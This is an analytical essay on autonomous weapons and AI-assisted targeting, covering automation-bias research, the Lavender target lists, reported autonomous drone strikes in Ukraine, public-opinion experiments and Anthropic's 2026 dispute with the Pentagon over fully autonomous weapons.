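*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment on how people respond to such advice. It involved 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, whose distinguishing features were partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly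 varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. That figure includes rounds in which the advice matched their first answer, so they probably switched considerably more often when it did not. People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of switching after advice from an AI. The chance rose to 25% for people with a moderate background, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do, and that people learn its limits as they gain more. Skill at the task also made people less likely to switch. Those who had failed every practice round switched more than 25% of the time on an AI's advice, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

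People were sometimes right to switch, since some of the advice was correct. When the adviser was described as extensively tested, they switched more often for a human analyst than for an AI. Israeli officers might therefore have approved a trusted colleague's list just as quickly, but colleagues would have needed far longer to produce 37,000 names. Abraham found that the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, had written a book under a pen name in 2021 recommending a machine to remove the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets.

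The participants were members of the public playing a game in which nobody could die, and officers with lives at stake might take more care. But the participants also had an easier task, because they gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. Officers reviewing Lavender's list started from its answer and, by their account, had little else to go on. An army that wanted real checks could have analysts assess the evidence before seeing the software's answer.

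People find it harder to stay alert when they check an accurate machine, but they also have more reason to defer to it. If Lavender were wrong once in 10,000 cases instead of once in ten, an officer who often overruled it would mostly be rejecting correct identifications. The capability-based reason for having a person check Lavender's list would then be weak.

### Whether brief approval is enough

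The approval the officers described gives investigators somebody to question, as arguments about responsibility require. But an officer who authorised a mistaken strike could truthfully say that the army had not required him to check, which shifts much of the blame to whoever made that policy.

The officer's approval would hardly satisfy someone who believes that a killer must consider the victim as a human being. The only fact the officer considered about the man was his sex, which is no reason to kill him. The officer approved the killing because the software had marked him. A critic who thinks that killing must be done for the right reasons would find this little better than letting a drone choose.

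The argument from soldiers' consent, as Skerker and colleagues make it, requires only that the attacker be capable of moral reasoning, and even a hurried officer is. A Hamas fighter correctly listed as a target would therefore have no complaint on this ground, unless the officer's approval was so perfunctory that the machine had in effect done the targeting. People listed by mistake had not given anyone permission to attack them.

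Legitimacy-based arguments depend less on the individual officer. If an elected government knew how its army reviewed targets and accepted it, the strikes would have the government's authority whether each review lasted 20 seconds or 20 minutes. But citizens could judge the government's decision only if they knew about the practice, and the military denies that it exists.

An officer would need the evidence and the freedom to refuse, as well as more time, to decide on a strike rather than just approve it. An officer with 20 minutes but no access to the intelligence would still lack the evidence to judge the target. Pressure from above can also limit the freedom to refuse, and one officer quoted by Ynetnews said that superiors were "always pressuring us" for more targets. Meaningful human control requires more than the approval the officers described, but many proposed rules on autonomous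 weapons would not cover Lavender, because it does not fire weapons and a person authorises each strike.

### How jamming favours autonomy

The pilot of a small attack drone usually watches live video from its camera and steers it by radio. A jammer drowns out the video and control signals with noise on the same frequencies. As the drone approaches its target, it moves farther from its pilot and closer to the enemy's jammers, so the link often fails when the pilot needs it most. Jammers can also block the satellite signals that drones use to navigate.

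Some drones avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which radio noise cannot affect but which limits their range and can snag. Others let the pilot pick a vehicle on the screen, and software then keeps the drone pointed at it even if the link fails. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, this was the only large-scale use of machine vision in either side's attack drones by August 2026. But if jamming cuts the link before the pilot can see the target, the drone must find one by itself or be wasted.

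The drone already carries a camera and a computer, so letting it choose targets may require little new hardware. Jamming then becomes much less useful to the defender. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) discusses this change and the use of decoys to fool the software.

An army can gain from autonomous drones long before their software is good at telling civilians from soldiers. In a hypothetical case, a commander sends 100 piloted drones into heavy jamming. Ten destroy military vehicles and 90 crash. Of 100 autonomous drones sent into the same jamming, 50 destroy military vehicles, 10 destroy civilian ones and 40 crash. The autonomous drones destroy five times as many military vehicles, but one in six of the vehicles they hit is civilian. A commander who is short of drones and losing ground may choose them anyway. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous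 race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that such incentives will "completely push aside human targeting".

### The test near Bakhmut

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (June 2026) made public a test from about two years earlier. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who spoke to the magazine at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. He said that Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near Bakhmut in what he called "Terminator mode". The drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. People later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck.

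UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* notes that Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only evidence for these deaths. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Kokhanovskyy knows the industry well, but as a drone maker he also has a commercial interest in reports that drones work. Even if he is right about the result, an inspection afterwards could not show how the drones had picked their targets or what else they had flown past.

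The claim to be first also depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Mines do under the Red Cross's definition, and they have killed soldiers for generations. The new element here would be a weapon that flies around searching for people.

If the test happened as he described, it provides little evidence about whether machines can recognise civilians, because the drones were set to attack everything in the area. Civilians' safety therefore depended entirely on the people who chose the area and the time. That may be adequate at a front line that civilians have left, but it would not protect soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender, since the drones would attack them too. The arguments from dignity also apply, because no person chose the particular soldiers who died.

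### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya, a small winged drone, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, as reported in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Ukrainian investigators believe that operators had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station and pick its final target there without them. They say its software had been trained to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before it reached any tanks.

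The evidence is much better than for Bakhmut because the investigators had wreckage. Meduza describes what they found there and in other Molniya drones that had struck the city:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals.
- They carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a civilian computer the size of a small circuit board that costs a few hundred dollars.
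- The computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was not encrypted. Experts could see stored images of the terrain, which would help it stay on course, and code that listed the kinds of object it had learned to attack.

The missing antenna and the radio silence suggest that nobody was steering the drone at the end, but a drone without a pilot might have been flying to fixed coordinates, as cruise missiles have done for decades. The claim that it was choosing a target depends on its code, and outsiders rely on Ukrainian experts, whose country is at war with Russia, for an account of that code. New York Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that they were Jetson Orins. The newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

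Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system had killed civilians. On the investigators' account, the drone hit a building, which a piloted drone can also do, and did not mistake anyone for a soldier. If so, the strike does not prove the old warning that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers.

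The people who launched the drone chose to attack a petrol station in a city, and better software would not have corrected that choice. A drone that flew perfectly and found the propane tanks might have killed more people. A machine that makes fewer targeting mistakes than a soldier may still break the laws of war just as often, because it can carry out an unlawful order accurately.

In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) considers who intended the three deaths and writes that the operators had chosen "a target category, not a victim". That makes it hard to convict them of deliberately killing these three people, but they still bear some blame because they knew where they were sending an explosive drone and could expect civilians to be there.

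### Useful before proven reliable

No government openly proposes to use weapons that fail the legal requirements, but armies at war have used weapons before anyone established that they meet those requirements. According to the officers, the Israeli army extended its use of Lavender after checking one sample, in which one name in ten was wrong. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing autonomous drones on Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. There are no public figures on how often these drones attack the wrong target, or on how their error rate compares with that of soldiers.

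Ukraine's position is less clear than its rules suggest. Its defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stage. But its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. No reports of deaths from those tests had appeared by late August. The tests may be compatible with the rules if the ministry treats tests differently from normal operations, but a test with live weapons in occupied territory can still kill people.

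The figures that armies and manufacturers publish tend not to measure how often targets are chosen correctly. UNITED24 Media reports that Ukrainian interceptor drones, which attack other aircraft, succeed up to 95% of the time with help from AI, but that is the rate at which they hit the aircraft they chase. A mistaken choice of target would put almost no civilians at risk, because these drones operate in the air over the front.

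Ukrainians have a serious argument for moving quickly. Their country was invaded, and a drone that gets through jamming may stop an attack that would kill Ukrainian soldiers and civilians. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat will use whatever means it can. He also called the human in the loop "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine. The need to survive is a stronger justification on a front line emptied of civilians, where the main risk is to enemy soldiers, than in a city. But it doesn't resolve the objection that it is wrong for a machine to choose which of those soldiers dies.

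Outsiders may find it harder to learn how reliable such weapons are once armies use them. Small Wars Journal notes that a drone with no data link may leave no operator's log and no video. Investigators could read the Zaporizhzhia drone's code only because its makers had not encrypted it. If they encrypt the next one, investigators may not be able to tell from the wreckage what it was searching for.

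## Survey experiments on what people object to

Outsiders can rarely find out how often an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong people, but people's beliefs about this strongly affect whether they accept such weapons. In experiments, many people who would otherwise reject an autonomous drone choose it after reading that it would mistake fewer civilians for fighters. Reading that officers would be held responsible for wrongful deaths seems to change few minds.

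### Early polls and the wording of the question

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked 1,000 randomly chosen Americans how they felt about weapons that could take people out of lethal decisions altogether, and invited them to explain their answers in their own words. *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013) reports that most people across the political spectrum opposed such weapons, and that current and former members of the military were among the strongest opponents. According to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, 55% were opposed, and their most common reason was a capability-based one, that machines cannot equal human judgement of a situation.

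Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, then tested whether a more favourable description would reduce the opposition. Among Americans who read no description, 48% opposed the weapons and 38% supported them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that support was 61% when the question described the weapons as protecting American soldiers and working better than the alternatives, and 41% when it described them as offensive and no more effective.

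Carpenter objected on the blog Duck of Minerva that these were leading questions. They mentioned only military advantages, so she thought they measured what people would accept for expediency rather than in good conscience. Horowitz replied that he had claimed only that opposition depends on context. He added that plain questions are biased too, because people who dislike all weapons will say they dislike autonomous ones.

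The largest polls use plain questions. In December 2020, Ipsos surveyed 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and found that 62% of respondents opposed lethal autonomous weapons and 21% favoured them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021). Opponents could give more than one reason. *Algorithmic Aversion* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka 2023) reports that 66% of them said the weapons would cross a moral line, 53% that they would be unaccountable and 42% that they might malfunction.

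The most common reason in these answers was legitimacy-based, whereas Carpenter's respondents most often gave a capability-based one. People may agree with a moral statement a pollster offers even if they would not have thought of it themselves. A better way to learn which reason matters is to change one fact about the weapon and see whether people change their minds.

### Testing error, responsibility and dignity

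Rosendorf and colleagues ran a survey experiment in June 2022 with 999 American adults, who were somewhat better educated than the country as a whole. Everyone read that a UN-mandated force fighting the Islamist group Boko Haram in Nigeria had learned of a suspected training camp in a village. The commander could attack it with a remote-controlled drone, whose pilot would choose the target, or with an autonomous drone, whose software would choose it. Either drone would keep the troops out of danger but might mistake civilians for insurgents.

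The researchers randomly assigned people to read different information about that risk, then asked which drone the commander should use. They reported most of the results as changes in the odds of choosing the autonomous drone. The odds are the share of people who chose it divided by the share who did not. The last three percentages below are approximations derived from those odds.

| What the group read about the risk of misidentifying civilians | Change in odds from the row above | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
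|---|---|---|
| No figures | – | 7% |
| Same risk for both drones | 2.0 times | about 13% |
| Modestly higher risk for the piloted drone | 10.2 times | about 61% |
| Much higher risk for the piloted drone | 1.2 times (may be chance) | about 66% |

Nearly nine in ten of those who read that the risks were equal chose the drone with a human pilot. If people had objected only to errors, this group should have split about evenly. Some may have doubted the figures, but many seem to have wanted a person to make the decision. However, a modest difference in risk was enough to change the choice of nearly half the sample. Those people seem to prefer human control only when it doesn't put more civilians at risk.

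About a third of people still chose the pilot when the pilot was much more likely to misidentify civilians. They may have disbelieved the figures or thought that a person must make the decision even if that leads to more mistakes, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. *People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) makes the second explanation more plausible. Across nine studies, people disliked machines making moral decisions even when the decisions turned out well. This was partly because they believed that machines can neither fully think nor feel, a belief that better target recognition would not change.

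The 7% in the first row partly reflects low expectations of the autonomous drone's accuracy. In a separate survey, 300 Americans read the same story without any figures and estimated the risk of misidentification, on average, at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. An army could therefore gain a lot of support by convincing the public that its machines were more accurate, even if the machines had not changed.

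The experiment had no group in which the autonomous drone was the riskier option, although Carpenter had criticised Horowitz for leaving out unfavourable scenarios. It therefore shows how people react once machines outperform soldiers, but not how much support machines gain as they approach soldiers' performance.

To test whether responsibility affected people's choices, the researchers told another group that the risks were equal and that officers would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians. This group chose the autonomous drone about as often as the group told only that the risks were equal. In the group given no figures, only 8 of 216 people mentioned responsibility when explaining their choice.

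When asked in a further survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for civilians killed by an autonomous drone, and 55% said the same of moral responsibility. But those who thought so were no less likely to choose the autonomous drone. The experiment may also have been a weak test, because one sentence about accountable officers would hardly reassure someone who, like Sparrow, thinks that nobody could fairly take the blame. Other people may have already assumed that somebody would take it.

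The researchers could not vary dignity in the same way, because critics believe that an autonomous weapon violates it in every scenario. Instead, a month later, they asked 836 of the participants three questions to measure their concern about dignity. One asked whether even terrorists should be treated with dignity, another asked whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and the third was about a machine that carries out executions. Participants who were more concerned about dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. This evidence is weak, because the question about who may kill nearly repeats the choice between the drones, and because the relationship was not statistically significant in the groups that read that the piloted drone was riskier.

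In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a drone under human control and being killed by one controlled by a computer program, but 41% thought being killed by the program was less ethical. None of the participants who explained their choice of drone used the word "dignity". One wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands", which is close to Asaro's principle. Some people therefore hold a legitimacy-based objection but do not describe it as philosophers do.

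### Other countries and other uses

Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues (2026), in *Mind over Metal*, repeated the test of error in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They also varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, because earlier scenarios about terrorists might have made people more willing to approve. The Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* reports that information about the risk of misidentification affected people similarly in all four countries, and that the enemy's identity made no significant difference.

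The result about error therefore applies well beyond the United States, although overall support differs by country. People in China were more supportive than people in the other three countries. A 2018 Ipsos poll had suggested otherwise, with 60% opposed in China and 52% in the United States, according to Human Rights Watch's *Poll shows strong opposition killer robots* (2019). The weaker results for responsibility and dignity come only from American samples.

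*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a much larger survey, which covered autonomous weapons alongside other military uses of AI. The respondents were 9,000 people, 1,000 in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. In January 2026 they rated six uses from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

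That last system received the lowest rating in every country, but its average fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. Removing the human supervisor reduced approval more for lethal systems than for non-lethal ones.

The survey also measured principled opposition, for example by asking whether machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Across the six uses combined, people's answers to these questions were almost unrelated to their ratings (a standardised coefficient of −0.02, where zero means no relationship). For the fully autonomous lethal system alone, the coefficient was −0.17. The principle is therefore a source of opposition, but mainly to the use it describes.

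Even for that use, a general belief that AI benefits society predicted people's ratings about four times as strongly, with a coefficient of 0.74. Support for a ban could therefore weaken as people come to value AI at work or at home, even if they hear nothing new about weapons. People who thought AI was risky were slightly more favourable to its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that these people think their country needs such a powerful technology because its rivals will have it.

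The description of the defence system did not include its accuracy, so the system's low ratings may partly reflect fear of mistakes. It also did not specify whether the "enemy units" were people or missiles. The researchers expect that an offensive weapon would have provoked more opposition on principle.

### Moral conviction and stable attitudes

In *Morally opposed*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue that how stable a person's attitude toward a weapon is depends on both whether they hold it as a moral conviction and whether it concerns what the weapon inherently is or what happens when armies use it. They tested this in two American surveys. Moral conviction was common, but opponents had different kinds of reasons, and some of their attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians.

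Both members of parliament from the earlier example would therefore count as firm opponents in a poll that measured only whether people object on moral grounds, even though one would change sides once machines spared more civilians.

A more direct method is to ask people how well a machine would have to perform before they accepted it. *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment registered for May 2026, was designed to put this question to about 1,500 American adults, with autonomous weapons and AI judges as examples. The answers would come close to measuring an expiry condition, since a person who refuses at every level of performance probably has a reason that better performance cannot remove.

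### Weapons that people reject by category

People do not judge every weapon mainly by its results. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) asked 1,046 American adults in January 2023 to each compare ten pairs of possible strikes on a Chinese or Russian factory making weapons for a war with Japan. The researchers randomly varied the weapon, the chance of success (65% or 95%) and the number of deaths ("some", "many" or "a massive amount"). This method, called a conjoint experiment, can show how much each feature matters when the others stay the same.

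| Change to the strike, with the other features held equal | Effect on approval (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Cluster munitions instead of conventional weapons | −0.24 |
| Chemical instead of conventional weapons | −0.73 |
| Biological instead of conventional weapons | −0.76 |
| Nuclear instead of conventional weapons | −0.91 |
| "A massive amount" of deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |
| A 95% chance of success instead of 65% | +0.18 |

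The death toll strongly affected approval, but switching from a conventional to a nuclear weapon reduced approval more than raising the toll from "some" deaths to "a massive amount". If people came to see autonomous weapons as they see nuclear ones, learning that they were more accurate might matter much less than it did in the experiment about Nigeria.

Allison and colleagues did not test autonomous weapons, however, and these weapons may not yet belong in that group. Nuclear weapons have burned cities and caused radiation sickness, and people may have had these effects in mind even when the description mentioned only "some" deaths, whereas an autonomous drone can do the same damage as a piloted one. The cluster munitions result also suggests that a treaty alone may not create a strong taboo, at least among the citizens of a country that stays outside it. More than a hundred states have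 banned these weapons, but the United States has not, and Americans in the study disliked them only a little more than ordinary bombs.

### The Martens clause and the public conscience

Public attitudes could also have legal weight through the Martens clause, which appeals to the "dictates of public conscience" where no treaty applies. The clause dates from the 1899 Hague peace conference, and the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions repeat it in modern wording. Human Rights Watch cited the clause in *Losing Humanity*, which led Carpenter to run her 2013 survey.

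On the broadest reading of the Martens Clause, a weapon is unlawful if the public conscience condemns it, even if no treaty mentions it. On a narrower reading, the clause only prevents states from arguing that whatever the treaties leave out must be allowed. Campaigners need something close to the broad reading for polls to count against a weapon in court. On the narrow reading, polls can still help persuade governments to write a treaty.

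A poll is also an uncertain guide to conscience. Carpenter argues that conscience means what people think is right, so support based on a weapon's usefulness should not count. *How to Engage the Public* (2015) warns that questions about particular uses can bias a survey meant to establish whether the weapons are permissible in themselves. It adds that emotive wording or descriptions that make robots seem human can also distort the answers. Horowitz thinks anyone who claims to speak for humanity's conscience should have to meet a high standard of evidence.

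Carpenter's objection works better against Horowitz's experiment than against the later one about Nigeria. Horowitz's questions offered people military advantages, whereas the Nigeria experiment offered a lower risk to civilians, which Carpenter herself counts as a moral reason. People who chose the autonomous drone to protect civilians were still making a moral choice. If their view is part of the public conscience, the clause may prohibit inaccurate autonomous weapons but permit accurate ones. The legal objection would then depend on the error rate.

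### Popular arguments and sound ones

These experiments help predict how durable public support for a ban would be. Support that comes mainly from fear of mistakes could fall quickly if people came to believe that machines make fewer of them. But someone could choose the safer drone for the single attack in the Nigeria story and still support a treaty ban, perhaps because of arms races or the danger of coups. The participants also read a single set of undisputed figures, whereas in a real debate critics would challenge the error rates an army published.

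The experiments cannot show whether an argument is sound. Sparrow's claim about responsibility depends on whether anyone can fairly be blamed for a machine's choice, and counting the people who mentioned responsibility (8 of 216) does not settle that. Most people have never heard the argument. Even if they had heard it and disagreed, they could be wrong, just as the 62% who told Ipsos they opposed the weapons could be. Horowitz also notes that people often struggle to put their moral attitudes into words, so a reason missing from their written answers may still have influenced them.

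Public opinion is relevant when an argument uses it as a premise. In 2016 Sparrow argued that sending a robot to kill is disrespectful partly because most people already feel that it expresses contempt for the victim. The finding that 71% of Americans saw no difference in dignity between the two drones counts against that premise. Sparrow could answer that people may feel the contempt without calling it a matter of dignity, and point to the 41% who thought killing by software was less ethical. But 41% is a minority, and some of them may have been thinking of civilians killed by mistake.

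## Anthropic's refusal to supply fully autonomous weapons

Many participants in the Nigeria experiment rejected the autonomous drone until they read that it would misidentify fewer civilians. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, gave a similar reason in February 2026 for refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, saying that current models were not reliable enough. In the same statement it refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, but on principle. The government responded by trying to cut the company off from all federal and military business, and the two sides were still in court in November.

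### The demand for "any lawful use"

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or block a use that broke the terms.

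In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit every lawful use. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would ever hold "veto power" over the Pentagon.

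He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a term meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the label and told military contractors to end all business with the company, including business unrelated to defence. In early March he formally applied the label under two laws, and Anthropic sued in two courts.

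### A principle and a matter of timing

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) calls mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. This objection grows stronger as AI improves, because the picture would become more complete.

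His objection to fully autonomous weapons is instead that today's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, "are simply not reliable enough" to run them. He writes that partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine are vital, and that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". But Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that put American troops and civilians at risk. It had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

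This is a capability-based argument, so it would no longer apply once the weapons were reliable enough, and Anthropic was offering to help make them so. It gives no reason to oppose a reliable drone killing the three soldiers loading rockets.

Amodei adds that without proper oversight, the weapons cannot be relied on to exercise the critical judgement that professional troops show every day. He says they need "proper guardrails, which don't exist today". These guardrails could be people who catch the software's errors, in which case a better model would need less oversight. They could also be laws and institutions that settle who may use such weapons and who answers for them, which no improvement in the model would achieve. Amodei does not specify which he means, but the word "today" suggests that Anthropic expects the guardrails to exist eventually.

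Amodei had given another reason a month earlier in an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, the essay lists swarms of fully autonomous weapons among four technologies that autocracies could use to oppress their citizens. Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". The Decoder reports that his main worry about the weapons was too few "fingers on the button", which is close to the argument that soldiers protect citizens because they can refuse orders. The essay also uses "guardrails" for limits that would prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism", which gives some support to the institutional reading of the February statement.

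In private, Amodei mostly argued from reliability. He told the Pentagon in January that his proposals came from knowing how "these particular models behave". The company raised reliability even on surveillance, warning that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Yet Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". These positions are compatible, since a company can make it a value not to sell weapons that fail. But talking about values made it easy to mistake the limit on weapons for a permanent moral objection.

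### Responses to the refusal

Some readers immediately noticed the difference between the two limits. One worried that employees and others who had rallied behind the company had missed it and would be surprised if Anthropic later supplied the weapons. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* says that AI companies in general do not oppose such weapons outright but "just think they're not ready yet". By contrast, Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) treats a human in the "kill chain", the series of decisions before a strike, as a partial protection for democracy. That interpretation fits Amodei's January essay better than his February statement.

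Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* describes Anthropic's limits as "ethical red lines". The organisation sees the Pentagon's rejection of them as a sign that the Pentagon will not uphold meaningful safeguards. It repeats its warnings about civilians and accountability and its call for a treaty, and adds that biased software could disproportionately harm women, people of colour and people with disabilities. If the models became reliable, Human Rights Watch could still object on accountability grounds, but Anthropic's main stated objection would no longer apply.

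Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks the attention to companies' red lines distracts from the accuracy of the technology. She argues that language models make things up, often achieve only about 50% accuracy, and do badly in situations unlike their training data, which war is likely to produce. She says that if Anthropic admits its models are too unreliable to choose targets, they are also too unreliable to recommend targets to a person, who will tend to defer to them.

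The 50% figure depends heavily on the task and the model, and it is not an error rate for targeting. Developers have also released much better models since early 2026. But her point about consistency does not depend on the figure. If officers approve a model's recommendations as quickly as they reportedly approved Lavender's, requiring human approval adds little. Anthropic's distinction between advising and deciding therefore assumes that people check the recommendations carefully, and Anthropic cannot see whether the military does this.

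Scott Rutter, a retired army officer, accuses Anthropic of inconsistency in Small Wars Journal's *Selective Virtue* (2026). He notes that the company agreed to let the military use its models for missile defence, and says the models supported an American and Israeli campaign against Iran that struck more than 1,700 targets in its first 72 hours. The military says people made the final decisions in that conflict, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

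Rutter's charge is stronger against a company that objects to machine killing on principle than against one worried about errors. Shooting down missiles is a narrower task than identifying people, and a mistake is less likely to kill a civilian. Khlaaf's criticism is harder for Anthropic to answer because she accepts the company's standard and applies it to uses the company allows. She also points out that Anthropic had made proposals for autonomous drone swarms. Transformer describes a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled swarms, which Anthropic reportedly tried to enter.

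### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after Hegseth announced the label, Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the deal has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI work. OpenAI lists three red lines: the military may not use its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

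OpenAI relies partly on keeping its models in data centres and off "edge devices" such as the computer inside a drone. The reasoning is that a weapon in battle cannot depend on a distant data centre, because an enemy could cut the connection. OpenAI also runs software that monitors how the military uses its models.

Transformer considers this protection weak because a small vision program on the drone can make the final targeting decision after a much larger model in a data centre has done most of the work leading up to it. Transformer also cites a source who told The Verge that OpenAI's monitoring could not confirm whether a person had reviewed a strike.

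The contract allows "all lawful purposes" and keeps a person in control of weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon is under orders to update, does not require a person to approve each attack, so the contract may permit a drone like the one over the road.

OpenAI maintained that its contract locks in the law on autonomous weapons as it stood at signing. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) concludes that it probably does not, based on the published wording and 150 years of Supreme Court precedent. If that is right, the Pentagon could loosen the limit by changing its own policy, even if OpenAI's models never became more reliable.

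### Two courts and two laws

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. The government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could access Claude after the military installed it, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its officials also behaved as if they trusted the company. Days before labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk, Hegseth threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security. The day after he signed the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

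Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and exceeded what the law allowed. She struck down the label under that law. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But she noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

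On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the second label, which rested on a broader law from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that Judge Gregory Katsas read the law to cover anyone who "manipulates" a product in a way that denies the military some of its functions, even with good intentions. Anthropic could not alter a model already in use, but it shaped each new version through training, and the military would need new versions.

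*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI safety. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered subversion and deceit, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms, and that any replacement for Anthropic would face the same threat.

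The company's argument from reliability had partly worked against it. At a hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic thought that unpredictable models should not choose targets, but the judges suggested that unpredictability, along with distrust of the supplier, gave the Pentagon a reason to avoid Claude. But unpredictability alone cannot justify singling out Anthropic, since the models that replace Claude have the same fault.

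Neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough to choose targets, or whether any machine should.

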